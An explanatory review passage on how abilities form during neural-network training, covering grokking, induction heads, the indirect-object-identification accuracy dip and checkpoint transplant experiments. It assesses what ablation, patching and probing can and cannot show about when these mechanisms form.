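A control with random frequencies would measure the artefact directly, since any five frequencies would help the lookup table about equally. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) made this comparison for trained networks that add modulo 31. For every number of frequencies from 2 to 14, keeping the strongest input frequencies preserved more test accuracy than keeping the same number of random ones, and removing the strongest reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

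Tests that clean up the network more provide more of this help. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained small networks without attention on addition modulo 97 and saved each one when it first reached 99% training accuracy. At that point the networks got essentially no unseen pairs right. Swaroop then took the dominant frequency and phase from each neuron's weights, discarded everything else, and rebuilt the network with ideal waves. The rebuilt networks averaged 85% on unseen pairs. The same procedure applied to random weights gave chance accuracy, so the information came from training.

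The experiment supports the claim that the frequencies and phases were already largely in place, which is weaker than Swaroop's conclusion that grokking sharpens an existing algorithm. The rebuilding also gave every neuron a perfect waveform and equal strength, which the real network's neurons lacked. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and biases, accuracy at the early checkpoints was only 37–63%, depending on how many training labels were deliberately wrong. With tanh as the activation function, the original procedure failed even on the finished networks, which had learned a somewhat different version of the algorithm.

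### Is the output layer the missing link?

Some recent experiments suggest that competition with memorised answers is only part of the explanation. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31, using weight updates of fixed length so that the weights could keep moving while the loss was flat. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window they had chosen in advance, training loss varied by less than 8% in every run and accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

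At each checkpoint they also fitted a new output layer to the hidden neurons' activity, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the unseen pairs. The new layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. This test doesn't require a list of key frequencies, and it shows that the hidden layer already contained the information needed to generalise while the network's own output layer was still using it poorly.

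*ExPLAIND* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for a transformer adding modulo 113. Transplanting the embedding and output layers from the final checkpoint into intermediate checkpoints consistently improved their predictions, but transplanting other combinations of layers made them worse. On this account, the middle layers form a usable representation first, and the outer layers then align with it.

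That is closer to the "one link missing" state, but a rival mechanism can be present at the same time. An output layer that still produces memorised answers will be poorly suited to using the Fourier waves, and the same weight changes could both weaken the memorisation and improve the use of the waves. The two tests also differ in what they measure, since restricted loss detects only the waves that have reached the logits, while fitting a fresh output layer shows what the hidden layer could support.

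All these methods depend on an exact mathematical description of the task, which few tasks have. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the usual analyses assume Fourier waves are relevant, so they do not explain why training produces them.

### Grokking with facts instead of numbers

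No such formula exists for combining two facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". To answer when Barack's wife was born, a model has to get from Barack to Michelle, the "bridge", and then from Michelle to the year. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts of this kind about 2,000 entities, and on some of the two-step questions that follow from them. In one run, training accuracy passed 99% at about step 14,000. By then, accuracy on new two-step questions had not exceeded 9.2%, and it took around 50 times as many steps to approach 100%.

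Wang and colleagues could not filter the outputs by frequency, so they used activation patching, which they call causal tracing. At each checkpoint they patched in one activation at a time from a slightly different question and recorded how often the top answer changed. They used 300 two-step questions from the training set, which avoids a floor effect because the model answered these questions correctly at every checkpoint they compared.

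Wang and colleagues also read intermediate states with the logit lens, which converts a state into logits as if it came from the last layer. In layer 5, at the position of the first relation ("wife"), the bridge entity was readable throughout grokking. Replacing that state hardly ever changed the answer at the start, but its influence then grew considerably. They describe the changes in influence across checkpoints as "monotone and smooth". They infer that the model could already take the first step and was gradually building the second in its upper layers, and that memorised answers had previously bypassed both steps.

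This is good evidence for gradual growth, and it shows a missing connection more directly than the arithmetic experiments do, because the bridge was present before the answers depended on it. It is weaker evidence about abrupt transitions. Accuracy on new questions climbed over hundreds of thousands of steps, so a smooth internal change is less surprising here than during a sudden jump. Wang and colleagues also tracked a circuit found in the finished model, so they may have missed connections that mattered only early in training.

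He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, dispute that grokking on this task builds a new way of reasoning. They used transformers that apply the same weights at several depths, and tested them on facts that had appeared in training but never in a two-step question. They argue that the two-step path already existed for the other facts and that grokking connected these isolated facts to it. When they added training questions that used each isolated fact in both positions, the model began using the same path within 300,000 steps. Without these questions, it took more than a million.

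The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Wang and colleagues explained how a model learns to answer new combinations of facts that it has already seen combined. The model could gradually form a path for those facts first and later extend it to facts it has seen only in isolation. The study by He and colleagues also used the logit lens without patching, so it showed that the bridge was readable but not that the answers depended on it.

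One of their results shows why it is risky to infer a mechanism from an accuracy curve. When they added questions that used the isolated facts only in the second position, test accuracy again rose long after training accuracy, as in grokking. But the bridge entity was not readable in the middle layers when the model answered correctly, and the model later failed to combine newly taught facts with old ones.

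Experiments on two-step questions also cast doubt on the assumption that researchers can separate memorisation from the general circuit. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had memorised wrong labels for some training questions, and erased the bridge entity from their internal states. This substantially damaged the memorised answers too, although less than the correctly reasoned ones. Memorisation in these models partly relied on the general circuit's intermediate results. In such a model, a rise in excluded loss on the training set would not show that the model had stopped relying on memory, because removing the general circuit would also break some of the memorised answers.

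## Removing and patching heads across language-model pretraining

Researchers can remove or overwrite a language model's attention heads at successive checkpoints, although they can't filter its output for a known solution as they can with modular addition. The best-known experiment of this kind is on induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

### Induction heads at 200 checkpoints

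Olsson and colleagues trained two series of small transformers, one with only attention heads and one that also had MLPs. Each series had models of one to six layers, with 12 heads per layer. They trained each model for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. At each checkpoint, they removed heads one at a time and recorded how the model's predictions changed.

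The ability they tracked is in-context learning, by which they mean that a model predicts better when it has more preceding text to use. Their score compares two places in the same passages:

$$\text{score} = \text{average loss at token 500} - \text{average loss at token 50}.$$

A more negative score means more in-context learning. Before the transition, the gap between the two losses was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats, so the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as near its start. In the small models, the transition came after roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens of training.

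These were pattern-preserving ablations, each of which took two runs:

1. Run the model normally and store every head's attention pattern, which is the weight it gives to each earlier position.
2. Run it again with one head's output set to zero, forcing all the heads to use their stored patterns.

In the models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. Before the transition, the models did little in-context learning, and these heads did not yet account for it. Removing most other heads improved the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this damages ordinary prediction and leaves more tokens for context to help with, so the score can improve even as the model gets worse.

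They also tested whether removing a head undoes the transition. For 10,000 tokens from different passages, they compared how much the loss on each token changed over the transition with how much it changed when they removed a head. Removing an induction head tended to raise the loss on tokens that had become easier to predict during the transition. But in the six-layer model without MLPs, one head that was not an induction head had a similar effect late in training, and in the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head moved the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from the one expected.

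These ablations are strong evidence about which heads produce in-context learning, but weak evidence about how gradually those heads formed. If induction heads are the only source of in-context learning, removing them all must eliminate all the in-context learning the model has at that checkpoint. The ablation curve would then follow the in-context learning curve whether the heads took fifty steps to form or several hundred. The ablations would also miss an early previous-token head, because pattern-preserving ablation leaves its main effect intact.

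Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head's key could mix information from a token and the one before it, in learned proportions. This builds in the job of the previous-token head. One-layer models, which otherwise never go through the transition, now did, and two-layer models went through it earlier. This is some evidence that the need to form the link between the two heads had been holding the ability back.

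### What is known about larger models

The causal evidence weakens quickly as models grow. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues considered their ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP that does not really depend on it, and another head can compensate for the missing one. The researchers did not ablate their six full-scale models, which had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They estimated that the compute needed to ablate every head grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model 1,000 times larger takes about 10,000 times as much compute to test.

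For those models the evidence is mainly correlational. Induction heads and in-context learning appeared in the same window, but this overlap is less surprising with only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model. Olsson and colleagues also raise the possibility that models learn to combine layers in general during this window. Induction heads and other, unidentified mechanisms would then appear together, and researchers might attribute the effects of those other mechanisms to induction heads.

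*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* studied three public models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its roughly 7 billion parameters for each token. The study screened for induction heads using attention alone. It fed each checkpoint 2,000 sequences of random tokens containing the pattern A B … A, and counted a head as an induction head if, at the second A, it gave B at least 50 times as much attention as a typical other position.

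Two of OLMo's three final induction heads already passed at 10 billion tokens, 0.3% of the way through training. The third passed only at the last checkpoint, after about 3 trillion tokens. Two of Pythia's three final heads passed by 6 billion tokens, or 2% of its training.

A head passes the screen if it attends to the right place, whether or not the model's answer depends on it. The causal tests on OLMo cover only the final checkpoint, so they don't establish what its two early heads contributed at 10 billion tokens. For Pythia and OLMoE, the study also removed a group of heads at the first checkpoint where any head passed. Accuracy on the random-token task fell by about 10 percentage points in both models, so attending to the right place was already useful by then. But the heads in those groups lost the induction pattern before the end of training.

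The study also found an earlier change in the head that became Pythia's strongest induction head. The effective number of directions in which its output varied rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. At 1.07 billion tokens the head still gave B only four times the typical attention, and by 6.3 billion it gave 172 times. However, the early rise is a poor sign that an induction head is forming, because heads that go on to do other jobs show it too.

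The gap between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens also makes the heads appear to form later than they did. In a separate calibration at step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens), the study found a Pythia head that already gave B 125 times the typical attention.

### A task where the early model prefers the wrong answer

In the cases so far, early mechanisms at worst had no effect, but in a different task, early parts can push a model towards the wrong answer.

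Consider the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and *Interpretability in the Wild* traced how the language model GPT-2 small performs it. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. In outline, it works like this:

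1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and record this at the second "John".
2. At the end of the sentence, suppression heads read that record and steer the model away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy the name that remains, "Mary", into the prediction.

(The outline often stays the same during training even when the individual heads change, as *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found.)

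*Detection Without Suppression* (2026) followed this ability through 15 training runs. The runs covered two model families and three sizes, and nine of them were variants with a different random seed, data or initial weights. Accuracy was measured as how often the model gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John", which a model that cannot do the task should do half the time. In all 15 runs, accuracy fell below half before recovering. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, it was 41% during the dip. A score below chance means that the model systematically favored the repeated name.

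The study then replaced the activation at the second "John" with the activation from a sentence in which no name was repeated. This patch raised the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 0.94 during the dip and lowered it by 4.13 after recovery. Information at that position therefore pushed the model towards the wrong name during the dip, but strongly towards the right one by the end of training.

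As a control, the study patched a different position and found an effect of exactly 0.000. In these models, a position cannot use later tokens, so the two sentences have identical activations before the changed name. If the control position came before the second "John", as an exact zero suggests, the patch replaced the activation with an identical one, and the effect had to be zero.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used a stronger control in a longer study of the same dip. They replaced activations with random numbers of the same overall size, which alters any position they choose. In Pythia 160M, the changes in logit difference were:

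| Activation replaced | Replacement | Lowest point of the dip | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | From a sentence with no repeated name | +0.95 | −4.12 |
| Second "John" | Random | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| First "John" | Random | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| "Mary" | Random | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| Word after the first "John" | Random | −0.82 | −4.45 |

Every position had an effect, but the effect changed sign only at the second "John". Replacing the activation there with random numbers worked as well as replacing it with a real activation, so the effect came from destroying the information at that position, not from bringing in another name.

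Dahiya and Blondin also found the dip in nine further runs of Pythia 160M, where accuracy at the lowest point averaged 28%, and with names two tokens long. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording, the model at its lowest point ranked the right name higher only once. Meanwhile, its loss on ordinary text fell steadily, so the dip was not visible in the overall loss curve.

However, the below-chance accuracy only reflects which of the two names the model rated more likely. When accuracy was lowest, the model's top prediction was some other word on almost 99% of prompts.

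### What the change of sign means

Patching the second "John" raised the logit difference in the early model. If that model had a weaker version of the finished mechanism, the patch should have lowered the logit difference by between 0 and 4.13. The early model therefore used that position differently, even if some of the finished circuit's parts already existed.

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to an imbalance: the model learns to copy names before it learns to suppress the repeated one. To find the copying heads, they replaced heads one at a time on one set of prompts and kept those whose replacement helped, which left 21 of 144 heads in Pythia 160M. They then replaced the whole group at once on new names and sentences, setting each head's output to its average on sentences without a repeated name. At the lowest point of the dip, this raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M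 model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model.

They had selected heads that did harm, so the test on new prompts was essential. They also tested copying more specifically by replacing only the information that these heads took from the first "John" with information from the other name. The heads' support shifted to that name. This is good evidence that the heads copy names, but it concerns the first "John" and doesn't identify what carries the harmful information from the second.

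Suppression was almost absent at the same checkpoint. In the finished 160M model, one head contributed more to the right answer than any other, and replacing it with an average lowered the logit difference by 2.66. At the lowest point of the dip, this head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention from the end of the sentence, compared with 85% one thousand steps later. In two separately trained GPT-2 models, replacing the later suppression head had almost no effect at step 1,500, when an early source of information about the repetition was already harmful.

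The early checkpoint appears to lack part of the circuit and also to have an active competing mechanism. Copying the finished suppression head's weights into that checkpoint also moved the model part of the way to the right answer, as this explanation predicts.

A change of sign does not have to mean that any single part reversed its role, or that anything happened abruptly. Suppose the information at the second "John" affects the answer by two routes. Copying lowers the logit difference by 1 throughout training, while suppression raises it by an amount *s* that grows slowly from 0 to 5. If the two effects simply add, destroying the information changes the logit difference by

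$$1 - s,$$

which runs smoothly from +1 to −4. When *s* reaches 1, the patch has no effect at all and the position looks irrelevant, although both routes are active. A researcher who tested only that checkpoint would conclude that nothing was there. Patching each route separately would avoid the mistake.

Dahiya and Blondin can't tell how gradual the change was, because the released Pythia models have only one checkpoint per 1,000 steps around the dip, and most of the rise in the suppression head's attention falls between two of them. They also don't know why copying develops first. Suppression may only become useful once the model has started promoting the repeated name, or the training text may favour that order.

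An early sign change can also occur without a dip in accuracy. Dahiya and Blondin gave models prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", where the continuation should be a number above 23. They replaced the activation at the "23" with one from a prompt with a different starting year. This raised Pythia 410M's score by 0.10 at step 1,000 but lowered it by 0.67 at the end of training. The model was already right 55% of the time at step 1,000, so its poor use of the starting year could not be detected from its accuracy.

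Related reversals appeared in larger Pythia models and in OLMo. One of the smallest was in OLMo, where the early effect was only +0.04. The evidence for copying heads and a late suppression head together comes from three Pythia models, so these two mechanisms may not explain every reversal.

### Readable information and used information

When Pythia 160M gave the wrong name a higher score, its activations already contained the information needed to choose the right one. *Detection Without Suppression* trained linear probes to predict from the activation at a name whether that name had appeared before. At the second "John", the probes were right 99% of the time during the dip.

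The probes reached about 89% accuracy on a model with random starting weights, so most of the 99% was present before training began. Even untrained attention mixes some information from earlier tokens into each position, and a probe can learn to detect it. Training had still reduced the probe's errors from about 11% to 1%. Without the comparison to an untrained model, a researcher could attribute the full 99% to a repetition detector learned early in training, when much of it comes from the architecture.

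A probe can read information that the network ignores, so the network may not have been using even the information that training added. Patching the second "John" tests how the information at that position affects the network's output. The probe result alone would suggest that step one of the circuit was finished and helping, but the patch shows that the information there was, on balance, harmful. The repetition signal itself may not have caused the harm, because the patch also removed the identity of the name and everything else stored at that position.

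The same gap between reading and using appears in much simpler tasks. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) reports training transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, comparing, parity, addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, for 144 combinations of task, level and model. The paper counts a task as learned once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row.

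At many checkpoints, Billa also trained a probe on the last layer's activations to predict the correct output token. The probes could extract the right answer at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it. The model's output layer is also linear, so the answer was available in a form it could use, but its weights did not extract it correctly. This resembles the arithmetic networks in which a newly fitted output layer generalised thousands of updates before the network's own did.

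It is harder to tell how long the information went unused. Billa also recorded the log-probability of the right answer, which crossed the midpoint of its range 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy crossed 50%, when accuracy was typically between 0% and 15%. Some of the information that seemed unused when judged by accuracy may therefore already have been raising the right answer's probability. Testing this would require removing the probe's direction at the same early checkpoints and checking whether the log-probability fell. Naidu and colleagues used this kind of removal, but on networks that had already learned their tasks.

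### Parts that form early and connect late

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) combined reading and removal at successive checkpoints of the language model Pythia 70M to study a single MLP neuron that is active on German text. In the finished model, this neuron helps later neurons continue common German trigrams (three-token sequences). The later neurons detect the start of a trigram but respond properly only if the German neuron is active. They call this a contextual n-gram circuit.

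The study tracked three things through training: how well the German neuron's activity distinguished German from English, how well the model predicted a set of German trigrams, and how much worse it predicted them when the neuron was ablated. The ablation fixed the neuron at its average value on English text, which removes the signal that the text is German but keeps any constant background value that later parts of the model depend on.

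| Checkpoint | Approximate step | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | The model learned most of the trigrams, and the German neuron largely formed |
| 20 | 10,000 | Ablating the neuron raised the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | The neuron separated German from English almost perfectly; until about this point, ablating it had hardly affected the trigrams |
| 100 | 90,000 | Ablating the neuron raised the loss on German text by over 10% |

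By the end of training, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on the trigrams, even though the model had learned to predict them early on without using the neuron. The abrupt gain in performance came from the separate parts. The connection between them grew gradually over tens of thousands of steps, while the trigram loss barely changed. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, meaning one assembled from circuits that already existed.

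Earlier checkpoints show that Pythia 70M first predicted the trigrams through one mechanism, then gradually came to depend on a different one, the circuit that includes the German neuron. Ablating only the final model would wrongly suggest that it learned the trigrams by forming this circuit, because its trigram predictions depend heavily on the neuron.

Quirke and colleagues tested whether the neuron worked through later components by separating its direct and indirect effects. To measure the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but restored every later component to its value in a normal run, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the logits changed. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone and gave the later components their values from the ablated run. On the trigrams, the damage came from the indirect effect. On German text in general, the neuron also had a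 direct effect, because it raises the logits of common German tokens.

The ablation effect may have grown because later neurons came to rely more on the German signal, or because the signal itself became larger. Fixing the neuron at its English average changes its activity more when its German and English activity are further apart. The score for separating the languages can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because even a small difference can separate the languages perfectly if it is consistent. Measuring the size of the difference at each checkpoint would help.

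The neuron was also unusual. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that distinguished German from English well at some point in training. Most did so only briefly, around checkpoint 10, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss for either language. A researcher who counted these neurons would see a large mechanism appear and then mostly disappear, even though the model had made little use of it.

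Connecting the parts did not improve Pythia 70M's trigram predictions, so it is unclear why the model connected them. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the connection prevents interference. A model has to store far more sequences than it has neurons, so unrelated text can partly activate the neurons for a German trigram. Requiring German context would suppress these unwanted activations, but a test on German trigrams would not show that benefit. Quirke and colleagues also chose trigrams for which the German neuron mattered in the trained model, so their result does not describe German trigrams in general.

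The training schedule may also have contributed to the early jump. Pythia's learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rises steadily during a warm-up at the start of training. Quirke and colleagues think this could partly explain why so many abilities appeared together around checkpoint 10. Olsson and colleagues' small models had a similar warm-up, which ended at 1.5 billion tokens, during their own transition. Retraining the same model with a longer or shorter warm-up would show whether the timing of the jump changes too.

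## Moving parts between earlier and later checkpoints

Unlike ablation, transplanting a part into another checkpoint can reveal that the part already works while the rest of its mechanism is unfinished. A failed transplant is harder to interpret, because the part may work but receive the wrong inputs in the other checkpoint.

### Late attention in an early model

Gopalani and colleagues tried transplants in both directions between checkpoints of their grid model from steps 4,000 and 50,000, before and after the error dropped near step 15,000. The model is a small version of BERT, a transformer in which every position can attend to every other, and has four layers with eight attention heads each. It trained for 50,000 steps, each on 256 new grids with about 30% of the numbers hidden.

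To confirm that before the drop the model only copied its input, Gopalani and colleagues replaced the marker for a missing number with an ordinary number, such as 0.44, and the model returned 0.44. It did the same on grids of unrelated random numbers, where the missing entries cannot be predicted from the visible ones. The researchers found this behaviour at steps 1,000, 4,000 and 14,000.

These results make hidden progress in the output unlikely. Each number in a grid is the sum of two products of random values between −1 and 1, so its average square is 2 × ⅓ × ⅓, or 0.222. A model that puts zero in every gap therefore has a mean squared error of about 0.222 there. At step 14,000, the average square of the model's outputs in the gaps was 0.000016. Even if those outputs were perfectly proportional to the right answers, they would be less than 1% of the right size. A rival mechanism could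 have hidden a working one only by cancelling its output almost exactly. Of the four possible states before a transition, only "absent" and "one link missing" are plausible here.

Gopalani and colleagues then transplanted the key, query and value weights of every attention head and left everything else in place.

| Model | Error on visible entries | Error on missing entries |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4,000, unchanged | 0.00034 | 0.2236 |
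| Step 4,000, uniform attention | 0.00032 | 0.2236 |
| Step 4,000, attention weights from step 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.2246 |
| Step 50,000, unchanged | 0.00009 | 0.0128 |
| Step 50,000, uniform attention | 0.0037 | 0.2183 |
| Step 50,000, attention weights from step 4,000 | 0.00095 | Not reported |

Gopalani and colleagues conclude that the attention layers had little effect on the output before the drop. The ablation supports this well for step 4,000, but the transplant supports it less well than they suggest. The late attention weights did not fill in the missing entries, but they did affect the output, raising the error on visible entries about 15-fold. The researchers play down the error of 0.005 because it is close to the finished model's total error. But most of that total comes from the missing entries, and the finished model's error on visible entries alone is below 0.0001.

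The early heads may still have computed something useful. Many of the late heads attend to entries in the same row or column, which requires information about each entry's position. That information comes from the positional embeddings, a table with one vector for each place in the grid. In the finished model, places in the same column have similar vectors, but this grouping was visible only from step 20,000 onwards, after the drop. The late heads therefore probably could not use the position information they received at step 4,000.

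Two tests on the finished model show that it depends heavily on these early inputs. Shuffling the positional embeddings raised the error on missing entries to 0.5687, more than twice the error from filling every gap with zero. Gopalani and colleagues also made attention uniform in six first-layer heads, which they think prepare the embeddings for later layers. This raised the error from 0.0157 to 0.1038.

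The failed transplant does rule out one possibility, that the key, query and value weights were the only thing the early model lacked. Otherwise it fits two quite different histories. The attention mechanism may have been absent at step 4,000, or the early heads may have been partly formed but without usable positions to work on. (Late heads may also write their results in directions that the early layers do not read.)

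The reverse transplant can better decide between these, because it puts the early heads in the finished network. The test depends on the error on missing entries, but Gopalani and colleagues report only the error on visible ones. A missing-entry error near 0.218, the level under ablation, would mean that the early heads added nothing the finished network could use, while a clearly lower error would mean that they had partly formed.

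The attention tests also skip the 11,000 steps between the early checkpoint and the drop. The copying test at step 14,000 covers most of that period, but it measures only the model's output. In the number-adding model of Gopalani and Hu, attention shifted towards the right inputs while the error was nearly flat, and the same could have happened here. The grid model's token embeddings, which represent the numbers themselves, were already close to their final arrangement by sign and size before the error fell. This may not have been preparation for filling gaps, since copying a number also requires the model to represent it properly. Repeating the ablation and both transplants at steps 10,000 and 14,000 would take little compute in a model this small.

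The evidence about the finished model is much stronger. Gopalani and colleagues gave it a grid with every sign reversed, but replaced each attention head's output with its output on the original grid. The model then filled the gaps with values close to those of the original grid (error 0.014) and far from those of the reversed one (error 0.8066). Reversing the signs preserves a grid's structure, so the inserted activations were of a kind the model normally produces. Damage from unusual values therefore cannot explain this result, though it could explain the drop in performance under uniform attention.

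### Retraining one part in a finished model

A transplanted part has to work at once with weights that developed without it. Retraining gives the part time to adapt. Gopalani and colleagues reset one type of component to random values, froze all the others at their final values, and trained the model again:

- The MLPs and the token embeddings learned without a plateau.
- The attention layers went through a plateau and a sudden drop, which came earlier than in ordinary training.
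- The positional embeddings had the longest plateau. Their drop came just before step 40,000, compared with step 15,000 when the whole model trained together.

If one part of a model plateaus only because other parts are still untrained, freezing those other parts in their finished state should remove the plateau. In the earlier two-factor example, where the output is *a* × *b*, fixing *b* at 1 makes *a* grow at a rate proportional to 1 − *a*, which is fastest at the start. The MLPs and token embeddings also learned without a plateau under this test, but the attention layers still had one, so some of the delay must come from within them.

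A plausible reason is that attention itself contains products. A head's queries have to match its keys, and a good match is useful only if the value weights carry the right information. A similar difficulty arises for the positional embeddings even with trained heads, because a head compares the vectors of two positions and both are random at first.

Oddly, the positional embeddings took longer when trained alone than the whole model did. In ordinary training, the embeddings and the attention layers can develop any code for position that works for both. With the attention layers frozen, the embeddings may have to match the code those layers already use. If so, transplants between checkpoints would fail for the same reason.

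These runs therefore show which parts are slow to learn when the other parts are already in place, but not when each part formed in the original run. In a complementary result, Gopalani and Hu's number-adding model learned without a plateau when it had the finished attention patterns from the start.

A sudden drop in loss can also mean different things in different architectures. Gopalani and colleagues trained a two-layer GPT-style model on the same task, having it write out the completed grid one number at a time. Its loss also fell suddenly, but at that point it had learned to copy the visible entries, and it never filled the gaps as well as the BERT model did.

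### An ability that ordinary prompts do not bring out

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) report a more successful transplant in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, a study of image generation. They trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in small steps, guided by a description. Each image showed one circle, and the description gave its colour and size as a short list of numbers. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. Park and colleagues then requested small blue circles and used a separate classifier to check the colour and size of the results.

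When prompted for small blue circles, the models spent thousands of steps producing something closer to one of the classes they had trained on. Ordinary prompts began to work almost every time at around step 8,000 in some of the five runs, but never did in the others. Two interventions got the models to produce small blue circles in all five runs from about step 6,000.

One of them, which Park and colleagues call overprompting, exaggerates the request. An ordinary prompt might specify blue as 0.4 red, 0.4 green and 0.6 blue, and the exaggerated versions went as far as 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95. The other changes the description inside the model. An embedding module turns the description into a vector *h*, which guides the layers that draw the image. Park and colleagues strengthened the part of this vector that stands for "blue" and weakened the part that stands for "large":

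$$h' = h + \alpha\, h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\, h_{\text{large}}$$

Park and colleagues also moved the embedding module from the final checkpoint into earlier ones. In some runs, ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions, but in others they did not. According to Park and colleagues, the transplant succeeds when the final checkpoint responds correctly to ordinary prompts. When it doesn't, its embedding module has no solution to transfer, so a failed transplant is weak evidence about the earlier checkpoints' drawing layers.

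In the successful runs, the drawing layers could produce small blue circles about 2,000 steps before they did so in response to ordinary prompts. This fits the "one link missing" state, with the embedding module as the missing link. Accuracy on ordinary prompts rose abruptly at step 8,000, when that link was completed. By then, the drawing layers had already learned to combine the two properties.

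### Whether the hidden step was sudden

Park and colleagues think the hidden change at around step 6,000 was sudden, unlike the gradual growth behind grokking. None of their methods produced small blue circles before that point, but both interventions did afterwards, and the timing was nearly the same in every run. The models' responses to ordinary prompts also changed direction then, moving away from the familiar class and towards the correct combination. Classifier-free guidance, a standard way to strengthen a prompt's influence on a diffusion model, helped only after this turn.

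The consistency across runs is good evidence that something important changed at about step 6,000, but weaker evidence that the change was abrupt. Park and colleagues judged success by whether the image had the right colour and size, and they tested strengths only up to α = 4. Suppose a circle comes out blue whenever α times the drawing layers' sensitivity to the blue direction exceeds 2. With α at 4, the intervention starts to work when the sensitivity passes 0.5, even if the sensitivity has been rising steadily from zero. With α at 8, it would start to work at 0.25, which is earlier in training.

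A direct test would find the smallest strength α that works at each checkpoint. A steady fall in α across checkpoints would suggest gradual growth. If no strength worked until step 6,000 and a small one worked soon after, the case for a sudden change would be much stronger.

The methods that agree are also only partly independent. Overprompting and the change to *h* both push the model towards blue, and Park and colleagues computed the blue direction from an exaggerated blue prompt. The embedding transplant is a more independent check. But its failure before step 6,000 is ambiguous, like the failed transplant in the grid model, because the early drawing layers may have been unable to use the late module's vectors.

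### Whether an intervention reveals an ability or supplies it

An intervention that adds "blue" and subtracts "large" specifies much of the answer. Park and colleagues also tried four values each of α and β, and for overprompting they reported the best result from five prompts. They could therefore have supplied some of the ability they were testing for.

The best argument against this is that the same interventions failed on the early checkpoints. They were therefore not enough on their own, and the network must have changed in a way that made them effective. The drawing layers also had to produce a combination of colour and size that was absent from the training images, and a push towards blue does not guarantee that.

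Yet the interventions supplied the step from an ordinary description to a working vector, and without that step the model cannot do the task as a user would set it. Park and colleagues count a model as capable if it can produce the unseen combination by any means of prompting, including internal changes. By that definition, the ability was present at step 6,000, but the model could not do the task from ordinary prompts until step 8,000, if at all.

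The difference is largest in their experiment on photographs of faces. They trained a model on men with and without hats, but only on women without hats. Ordinary prompts never produced women with hats in 2 million training steps, although internal interventions began to work at around step 500,000. A similar gap appeared with shapes when half of the training prompts for red triangles left out the colour. Exaggerated prompts for blue triangles reached full accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

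As a further control, researchers could apply random changes of the same size to *h*, which should fail if the effect depends on the blue direction. Choosing α and β on one set of runs and testing them on another would remove the advantage of picking the best result. Researchers could also check whether the vectors that ordinary prompts produce at step 8,000 resemble the ones that worked at step 6,000. A close match would mean that the intervention had produced early the kind of vectors the model later learned to produce.

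### Better-controlled transplants from fine-tuning

Some of the most careful transplants come from research on fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on narrower data. These studies compare a model before and after the extra training but don't involve an abrupt jump, so they are useful here for their designs. Fine-tuning often leaves a model's internal formats similar enough that parts from one version work in the other.

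Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how the language model Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Given a list such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q" and the prompt "Box F contains the", the model should answer "apple". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task. They then ran a keep-only test on the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, setting all other heads to their average outputs and leaving the MLPs active.

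| Model | Extra training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all the weights | 82% | 72% |

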